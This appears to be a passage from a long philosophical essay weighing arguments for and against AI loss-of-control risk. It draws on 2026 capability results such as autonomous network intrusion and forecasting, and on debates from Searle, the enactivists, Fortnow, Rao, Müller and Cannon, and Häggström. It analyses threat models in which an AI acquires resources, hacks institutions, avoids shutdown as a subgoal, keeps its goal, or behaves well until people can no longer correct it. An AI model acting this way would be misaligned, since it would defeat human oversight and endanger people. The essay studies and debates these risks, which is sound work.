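Nobody can build AIXI, because its weights depend on K, which no program can calculate for every environment. Even if someone supplied the weights, working through all the possible futures would take far too much computation. A critic can therefore accept AIXI as a definition and still believe that any program that runs on a real computer will need shortcuts like those humans use.

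AIXI is also an odd model for a threat. Researchers at MIRI point out that it treats itself as outside the world, exchanging signals with it, and can't represent itself as hardware that someone could smash. AIXI shares this limitation with chess engines despite its generality, so even a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's formula wouldn't guarantee that an agent has an accurate picture of its own situation.

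### What a strategic threat would need

To contest control with people, a system would have to be able to predict how they would react and to influence some of them. It would have to account for the fact that it was a program running on particular machines, and for who could turn them off. It would also need to carry out long plans, gain access to other computers, and acquire money, hardware or helpers. Systems available in late 2026 have some of these abilities to a striking degree and others hardly at all.

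They are strongest at computer security. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore shows that the models can work out for themselves how to get through a network that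 nobody had deliberately left open, but not that they could beat an alert defender.

Forecasting partly tests how well a system understands people, because elections, wars and markets depend on what people do. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI. On a separate set of questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats this as a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. However, a system that predicts people's behavior well may still be poor at manipulating them.

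Long plans are hard to carry out because small chances of failure add up. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that GPT-6 can work alone for about 12 hours with 50% reliability, but for only 70 minutes with 80% reliability. If failures occurred at a steady rate, a system with a 50% chance of lasting 12 hours would have an 80% chance of lasting nearly four. The reported 70 minutes is much shorter, so GPT-6 must fail on more of the shorter jobs than its 12-hour figure suggests.

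A plan made up of ten 12-hour stretches, each with a 50% chance of success, would work about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that notices its mistakes and recovers will do better, and something as cheap as a $50 break-in can be tried again. A bid for power would be harder to retry, because a failed attempt might alert the people it was meant to defeat.

The same article describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without proper thought, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and many human shopkeepers have done as badly, but it suggests that acquiring resources honestly is still hard for these systems. A system with strong hacking skills might acquire them dishonestly instead.

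Robots would let a system act physically without human help. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid running models designed for robots picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Packing parts is much simpler than maintaining a power station, so for now a system would still depend on people to keep its computers running.

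How well a system models its own situation is harder to measure. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about language models, data centres and the companies that run them. But recalling facts about AI in general is different from working out, during a task, which machine the system is running on and who is watching it.

### Measuring generality

There is no agreed way to combine such results to judge how general a system is. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that neither had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

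The most detailed recent proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human intelligence into ten broad abilities, following a theory psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It then adapts the kinds of tests psychologists give to people, and scores each ability out of 10 for a total out of 100.

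| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but one score stayed at zero because neither model could store new information from its experiences and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia, and say that a system with a total of 90 could still be severely limited without long-term memory. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

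Critics think the total is misleading even as a summary. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting each ability equally, since 90% on processing speed earns nine points whether or not the system can remember anything between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strengths hide severe weaknesses. GPT-5's ten scores have an ordinary average of 5.7 out of 10, but their geometric average (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

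A geometric average suits a job that needs every ability and allows no substitute for a missing one. But developers often find substitutes. They give a model with poor memory a very long working text, or let it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they are costly, break easily and can create an illusion of generality. It makes sense to discount them when testing whether a machine has the abilities that people have, but not when assessing what it could do to us. A machine can be effective without human abilities, as Deep Blue showed by beating Kasparov without intuition.

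A test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a workaround can achieve. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like worlds in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to the AGI Society, the score rose to 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The model was the same in both cases, so anyone describing its capability has to specify the software around it.

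Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. It also lists ten faculties, though its list includes social cognition and metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. It explicitly measures what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. An evaluator would give unpublished tasks to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of people the system beats on each faculty.

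The framework is so far mainly a plan. Its sample profiles are for hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The last two are close to the abilities a strategic threat would need to model itself and other people. Burnell and colleagues also say that a system's propensities, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do, should be studied separately. The Hendrycks definition has a similar limit, because a system could score 100 without ever starting anything on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough.

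### What uneven profiles mean for the argument

The results for 2026 models are still uneven. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating office work. The AI running the San Francisco shop couldn't keep up with the rent, but in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

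Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, expects such gaps to persist. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive but predicts "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", with the best performance where a computer can check the answer. One plausible reason is that developers can run reinforcement learning on millions of problems when software can mark the answers, which it can't do for a business strategy or a diplomatic approach.

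Winning a contest against humanity would be an open-ended task, so this unevenness makes an imminent loss of control less likely. It is less reassuring about the longer term. A weak ability protects us only if the system's plan depends on it and the system can't compensate by using a tool, hiring a person or calling on another AI. Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten two years later. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts GPT-5's remaining gaps by whether closing them would require routine engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the one that produced today's language models.

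Because progress is uneven, AI may also gain dangerous abilities before general ones, so the absence of AGI is a weak reason to feel safe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids or financial systems. Another, which they call self-sustaining AI, could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. The first would pose a danger like MegaSyn's only if people directed it, and the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe only if it had goals of its own. The second is already close to what they worry about, even though it might fail half the tests that a well-educated adult would pass.

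### Is capability the same as power?

A system with all these abilities might still not be able to do much with them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people did ten thousand years ago, but they have far more power because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

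Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the view for a time of much stronger systems. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed more than the speed of AI progress will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must then go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want to reform such institutions as well as rely on them, and they count AI alignment as one defence among several. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents.

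They also doubt that the systems are as broadly capable as their test scores suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This matters for the loss-of-control claim because many forecasts of runaway progress assume that AI will take over AI research.

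People who expect broad capability to overcome these limits reply to the medical example that clinical trials delay a company that wants to sell a drug legally, but wouldn't delay a machine that wasn't seeking approval. Many of the obstacles that slow the spread of AI, including regulation, professional standards, procurement rules and customers' distrust, similarly restrain people who need permission. A system trying to gain power would try to get around them, and a broadly capable one would have many ways to do so. Institutions also run on computers and employ people, so the system could act on the institutions themselves through hacking and persuasion.

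Physical limits are harder to overcome. Cells take time to grow and factories take time to build, whoever is in charge of them. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter argued that a machine that thought much faster than people but had to work through human hands would have a strong reason to acquire tools as fast as itself. How quickly it could get them depends on facts about chemistry and engineering that nobody can settle by thinking about intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but people wanting a limit to exist isn't evidence that it doesn't.

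A system might not have to overcome the limits, because people may remove them. Wiener's missile machine got its power from the government that installed it. If companies and governments gradually hand over more decisions to AI because it decides well, its capability gives it power with their consent. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that a gradual handover leaves time to notice and correct problems. That is a good reply if the problems show up early, but a weaker one if a system behaves well only until people can no longer correct it, as Bostrom's paperclip machine does.

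In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but barely. The professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points per question to almost nothing in little more than a year. If the bots stop there, that will suggest a limit that extra capability can't overcome, perhaps because the events themselves are so uncertain. If they pull well ahead, the essay will lose one of its reasons for thinking that people can keep control.

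Resilience has been tested less. The simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into had no security team defending it, so the result does not show how much human defenders with their own AI tools would slow such a system down. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

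## The objection that machines have no desires of their own

Some philosophers think that a machine could have every ability it needed to seize power and still never try, because it would have no desires to act on. They think that real desire requires something beyond behaviour, such as consciousness or a living body, and that computers lack it. They may be right, and if so, a computer feels nothing, bears nobody malice and deserves no blame for what it does. But to refute the loss-of-control claim, they would have to show that a computer can't keep working towards a harmful outcome and adjust when people get in its way.

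### Searle on real motives

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle found it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill everyone in sight. But he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us on their own, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* reprints the passage.

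This objection draws on Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a set of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside looks up the characters by shape and passes back others, as the instructions direct. The people outside read these as sensible answers, but the person inside understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position, since it handles symbols by their form and only its users know what they mean.

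In the 2014 review, Searle argued that machines don't even compute in the sense that people do. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens in that person's mind. According to a passage in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a pocket calculator goes through electrical states that count as adding only because a conscious being can interpret them that way. Searle also denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess against Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of the board or anything else, and by the same reasoning a machine presumably can't literally plot against anyone.

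In an exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, Searle explained that his conclusion was just that running a program isn't enough by itself to guarantee a mind. He didn't think that only brains could have minds. An artificial heart doesn't need muscle, but it has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Similarly, an artificial brain would have to produce consciousness, whatever it was made of, and nobody knows how to build one that does.

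In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine concludes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs. Levine also considers the suggestion that consciousness will emerge as computers process more information. A mouse can feel fear and a laptop can't, so consciousness doesn't seem to be a matter of processing power.

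Searle anticipated the reply that we need only worry about how a machine behaves. He granted that behaviour is enough if we only want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess. But he said that if we fear a *maliciously* motivated machine, the malice has to be real, and it can't be real without consciousness.

Bostrom's paperclip machine isn't malicious, so Searle's argument against the fear of malicious machines doesn't address Bostrom's concern. MIRI points out that Bostrom's book takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a footnote, Bostrom disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but adds that the question seems irrelevant to the book.

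MIRI also gives a real case of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty code in the trading algorithms of an American firm, Knight Capital, made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. This supports the claim about serious damage, but it doesn't show loss of control, because the code wasn't working around anyone's attempts to stop it.

Searle also wrote that if an artificial brain has the wrong inner processes, its behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replies that this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle was discussing how to build a mind, and good behaviour doesn't prove that anyone has built one. But to judge whether a machine threatens human survival, people need to know what it will do.

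### Häggström's z-desires

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* that Searle's reassurance fails even if the Chinese room argument succeeds. According to Häggström, Searle has admitted that a computer program could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Suppose someone makes such a duplicate of a particular woman. The woman can form a new desire, for example that Manchester United should win the league or that humanity should disappear, and act on it. If Searle is right, the duplicate has no desires. But it must contain something that affects its behaviour just as her desires affect hers, or it wouldn't duplicate her behaviour.

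Häggström calls this a z-desire. The z stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that acts like a person but feels nothing. A z-desire could lead the duplicate to do anything that a desire could lead the woman to do. Searle would have to accept this or withdraw the admission.

But a copied brain tells us little about software that is unlike us, because it would have the woman's human drives. Häggström's second example, a chess program, is more useful. The program scores positions using numbers that it tunes by playing many fast games against versions of itself, keeping the values that win. It might come to give a high score to certain positions in which both its rooks stand on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. Nobody programmed it to favour these positions, but it would then manoeuvre to get its rooks there, and its opponent would face the same moves whether we call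 this a desire or only a z-desire.

Häggström then asks why a superintelligent paperclip machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way. The program aims to put its rooks on the c-file only because that helps it win, and its programmers chose winning as the goal. The example therefore shows that a machine can settle on means that nobody chose, but not that it can acquire a new final goal. That is enough for the paperclip story, in which killing people is also only a means. The example doesn't show how likely a real system would be to adopt such a means.

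A defender of Searle could argue instead that a machine without consciousness could never become capable enough to threaten us. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of a sneeze in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, on their book's website. The muscles that force the air out are separate from whatever produces the feeling of sneezing, and one could in principle wire up a brainless body to make the same movements. They think thoughts are similar, since a calculator does arithmetic without feeling what a mathematician feels. Even if conscious feeling serves a purpose in people, something else might serve that purpose in a machine, just as fireflies make light with a chemical reaction in their own cells while deep-sea anglerfish use glowing bacteria.

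Their evidence is weaker for general ability than for narrow skills. Calculators and Deep Blue can each do only one thing, and AIXI, which they also cite, can't run on any computer. They acknowledge that if superhuman planning in the real world needs consciousness, the reason must be something AIXI leaves out. They present their view as a best guess.

If planning well enough to defeat humanity does require consciousness, then any machine that could do it would be conscious, and Searle's reason for denying that it had real motives would no longer apply. We would then be safe only if nobody ever built a conscious machine, and Searle left open the possibility that somebody might.

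Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out conscious AI. Companies train their models to predict people, which might lead a model to copy some of whatever makes people conscious. They would prefer that companies make conscious AI less likely, because it could suffer and would deserve rights. They don't think consciousness would make much difference to how dangerous an AI is.

### What a living thing cares about

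MIRI compares an indifferent AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them if it is good at seizing limited resources. But an invasive species is alive and has to eat. Supporters of the *enactive approach*, a school of thought about the mind that began with the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela, argue that this difference matters a great deal because only something that has to keep itself in existence can care about anything.

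Their basic example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. Some of these assemble into a membrane, which holds the cell together and keeps conditions inside it within narrow limits by controlling what passes in and out. Proteins need those conditions to fold into working shapes, and without working proteins the metabolism would stop. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production *autopoiesis*.

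This circular dependence is called *organisational closure*. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) defines it in terms of constraints, such as the enzymes and membranes that channel a cell's chemistry. A system has organisational closure when each of its constraints depends on another constraint for its production and helps to produce another. The system still needs matter and energy from outside. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up fuel, but it lacks organisational closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

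Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist with a doctorate in AI, noticed a tension in this arrangement in 2005. A cell must let material in to make itself, but it must also keep the world out to remain distinct from its surroundings. It has to keep adjusting, and it dies if it gets the balance badly wrong. Enactive theorists say this is why sugar is good *for the bacterium* and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. They think human concerns, though far more complicated, also grow out of the effort to sustain something precarious.

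*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies three conditions for agency to language models. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself. Its standards of success and failure must come from that process. It must also be the main source of its interactions with the world, unlike a hospital patient whose needs are met by a nurse. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions because engineers maintain it and developers choose what to reward. They think it partly fails the third because it waits for a prompt, although software that feeds the model's output back to it makes it less passive.

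On this view, a chatbot has nothing at stake. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, which includes a 2026 interview with Di Paolo, explains that a living system in the chatbot's place would risk its own survival by saying the wrong words. A chatbot's words don't affect it in this way, although during training a model's outputs do determine how its developers adjust its numbers. Even then, the developers make the adjustments, and the model would stay intact if they stopped.

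### Can survival be a subgoal?

The same article contrasts Di Paolo's view with that of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI. Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it, even if survival was not one of them. According to the enactive view, Hinton has this backwards, because survival has to be a system's most basic concern before it can care about anything else.

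Di Paolo describes a machine that really cared as a robot that can keep its skills only by practising them but overheats when it works too hard. Given a job, it might ask to wait until tomorrow. When teaching at the University of Sussex, Di Paolo used to ask students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. Such a machine would be less useful than a chatbot that accepts work at any time.

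Hinton and Di Paolo mean different things by "needing to survive". Di Paolo means a system whose continued existence matters to it, while Hinton's argument requires only a system that can work out that its task will fail if it stops running. The Lisbon program has no stake in its own existence, but it could still predict that nobody will rebook a cancelled flight if its owner shuts it down on Thursday.

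Pursuing a target doesn't require any concern for oneself. A guided missile corrects its course when the aircraft it is chasing turns, and it destroys itself if it succeeds. An enactive theorist can fairly say that the purpose belongs to the people who built and fired the missile, but it is still dangerous to the pilot.

If the enactive view is correct, a machine can't fear death for its own sake, but it might still avoid shutdown in order to complete a task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that capable systems would do this, because people asked to fetch a coffee don't start gathering resources and guarding against interference. The evidence from existing chatbots is also disputed, partly because testers sometimes told them to pursue a goal at all costs. But Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that if people let these systems act freely with access to their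 bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

### Could a machine with nothing at stake be competent?

Jaeger has another argument that threatens the loss-of-control claim more, because it concerns what machines can do. The world contains far more facts than any creature can consider, so a creature has to work out which ones matter. A computer can search for the best option once someone has defined the options, but using search to decide which options to include would require another defined set, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison, and it has to eat to live. Jaeger thinks a program always operates in a "small world" that people have defined for it, and he expects programs to fail where the problem itself is unclear. He therefore considers a runaway general AI extremely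 unlikely.

If Jaeger is right that AI will do poorly on ill-defined problems, the loss-of-control claim is doubtful, since taking control from humanity is a very ill-defined problem. But much of the evidence since 2023 has gone against his prediction, including GPT-6 Astra's success in the unexplained game worlds of ARC-AGI-3. Those are still formal games, though, and the troubles of the AI-run shop in San Francisco fit his prediction better, so he could still be right about the messiest problems.

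Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models can often find their own mistakes when asked, but don't notice them unprompted. A person in a conversation can ignore or correct a wrong answer, but an agent making a cake alone could get 98% of the recipe right and still leave a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. Models may miss such errors because nothing is at stake for them, or because their training didn't reward checking, which developers can change. If agents become reliable on long, messy tasks without anything like a metabolism, that will be strong evidence against the idea that competence requires a stake in the outcome.

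Barandiaran and Almendros don't find their own view reassuring either. They call language models *automata*, meaning machines that aren't agents but can carry out complex operations without supervision. They also warn that people who dismiss the models as simple statistical processors overlook what the models can do and the risks they pose.

### Are we projecting?

Other critics think that people who worry about what machines want have been misled by their own language. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, argues this against Yudkowsky and Soares in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025). Fortnow models computing as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols by following simple instructions. Such a machine has no desires, but it can still behave in ways that nobody could foresee. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine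 from any program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow says that our failure to understand a program isn't evidence that it wants anything. If an AI seems to pursue goals, that is "a property of its training", and treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". Fortnow worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

Fortnow is right that a mysterious system doesn't necessarily have desires. But Yudkowsky and Soares also trace goal-directed behaviour to training, so training isn't a rival explanation. Nor does attributing the behaviour to training show whether it will stop when we want it to.

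One reader of Fortnow's post suggested using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, rather than from its physics or what its designers built it to do. Nobody could beat Stockfish by tracing its instructions by hand, and a player does better by assuming that it will find good ways to win. The reader noted that Rice's theorem makes the low-level approach look less practical, which is a reason to talk about goals. Such talk may be a metaphor, but we can test the predictions it leads to. If the Lisbon program stops as soon as an airline cancels, we were wrong to predict that it would work around obstacles.

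Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* makes a more sweeping objection. Rao defines "hyperanthropomorphic projection" as crediting AI with "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves, such as intelligence and intention, without a clear theory of what those traits are. He thinks special fears about superintelligence make sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine and its experience gives it a stronger grip on reality than ours gives us. He says people who fear AI skip the first condition and argue only about the second. They extrapolate from something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, to a superior mind, even though the count doesn't show that the program has a mind at all.

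Rao also complains that people use words such as "intention" for a thermostat, where they are harmless, and then for a godlike machine, where he thinks they mean nothing. He allows that a computer might have experiences. He thinks a robot with a location in the world and a body it protected might have them, but a model trained on the "junk heap" of the internet would not.

The timetable is a good argument against measuring intelligence by counting moves. But a timetable doesn't change when a bus breaks down, whereas a dispatcher's program can notice the breakdown and send another bus, whether or not it has experiences. The thermostat also helps answer Rao's question about what people are afraid of. It acts to bring about a certain temperature and corrects for disturbances. The feared machine would do the same for a much wider range of outcomes, using plans and a model of the people who might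 interfere. Rao can reasonably doubt that engineers will get from a thermostat to such a machine, but that is a doubt about capability, and his first condition doesn't help settle it.

Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, argues in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that we already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires, and that this is a greater danger than any future artificial mind. Treating machines this way could lead people to blame them for decisions that their owners should answer for. Knight Capital, for example, couldn't have excused its losses by saying that its software wanted to trade. But people can be fully responsible for a system they can no longer stop.

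Rao accepts that a powerful AI with a body and a rich experience of the world might pose a special problem, but thinks building one is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. A reader asked whether he believed that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to, and doubted all three. The first claim has become harder to defend now that Google DeepMind and others are building models to run humanoid robots, although none of those robots has to keep itself alive, as Di Paolo's would have to.

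## The objection that a general intelligence would question its goals

Searle thought a computer would have too little of a mind to turn against us. Other people expect a very intelligent machine to be safe because it would question a stupid or monstrous goal and give it up. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become more moral as they perform better. Müller and Cannon (2021) offer a more careful version of the idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They claim that the usual argument for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, works only if the word "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through, but they don't claim that AI is safe.

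### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that people may well build superintelligent AI, which would be out of their control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together these seem to show that superintelligent AI might have a goal that is fatal to us, and that we couldn't stop it.

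Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in the first premise means the kind people have, but more of it, which they call *general* intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In the second premise, Müller and Cannon say, the word means skill at finding the means to a goal somebody has already supplied, which they call *instrumental* intelligence. AIXI is an example, since it maximises whatever reward it receives and has no way to revise what counts as reward.

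According to this objection, each premise is true in its own sense, but the premises can't be combined. The mistake would resemble the old joke that feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so no feathers are dark.

The obvious repair is to use the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if that sense is general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes change them, and act on the new ones. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could realize that this was a strange way to live. A machine that surpassed us in every domain ought to be able to do the same.

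They doubt the first premise if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding the means to win at Go, and it isn't dangerous. They don't see why a system with more of the same skill would become dangerous.

Someone might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of a general mind, and the rest of that mind might question the goal.

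### Stepping outside the game

The second half of this dilemma depends on the paper's notion of a *frame*, which is roughly the set of things a system treats as relevant to its problem. For example, a chess engine's frame is the board. The term comes from the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of specifying which facts matter in a given situation.

Müller and Cannon discuss a story by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a computer has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. The computer works out that it would play better with more processing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play at all if someone turns it off. It might also study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. Unlike a real chess program, the imagined one can reason about the world beyond chess moves, which makes it dangerous.

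People often question their goals. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Someone in the middle of a game may realize they should stop and deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the problem of fighting and staying alive changes little. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

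Müller and Cannon then ask why a machine that could widen its frame enough to notice its own off switch would not also notice that its goal might need examining. They imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI suppose it could think that it might win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that world domination would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would improve them further. Müller and Cannon list ten other thoughts that the same people seem to assume it couldn't have, including that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing someone hurts them and is best avoided, that some things matter more than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. They can find no principle that would explain why the program could have the first four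 thoughts but not the other ten.

The general is an awkward example for this objection, though. She moves freely between frames, but always to win the war, and in the story she never asks whether it is worth fighting. Some generals have asked that question, but plenty of brilliant commanders never did. So a mind can apparently rethink its means very broadly without questioning its end.

### Four things a machine might do

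*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives a similar reply. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and therefore treats all intelligence as instrumental. If he is right, both premises can use the same notion of intelligence and the argument doesn't equivocate.

Müller and Cannon described four ways a superintelligent machine might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do it, reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They thought all four fit poorly with what we know about people.

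Häggström agrees that two of the four possibilities can be ruled out. A machine that surpasses us in every domain can't lack an ability that we have, so it could reflect. And in this debate, a machine's goal is defined as whatever it acts to bring about, so it can't adopt a new goal and keep acting on the old one.

A general intelligence would constantly review its instrumental goals, because planning consists mostly of choosing good ones. It is harder to say whether the machine would also reflect on its final goal. People seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, and extrapolating from this suggests that a more intelligent machine would do so even more, though Häggström more or less admits that the extrapolation is "wild". But whether a machine reflects on its final goal might simply depend on its design.

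The reply depends mostly on the remaining possibility, that the machine reflects on its goal and keeps it. Suppose something prompts a paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. If it switched to preserving ecosystems, it would stop making paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. Writers on AI risk use the term *goal integrity* for the idea that keeping a final goal is usually a good way to achieve it.

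The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips in some deeper sense, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this was never a paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that instead".

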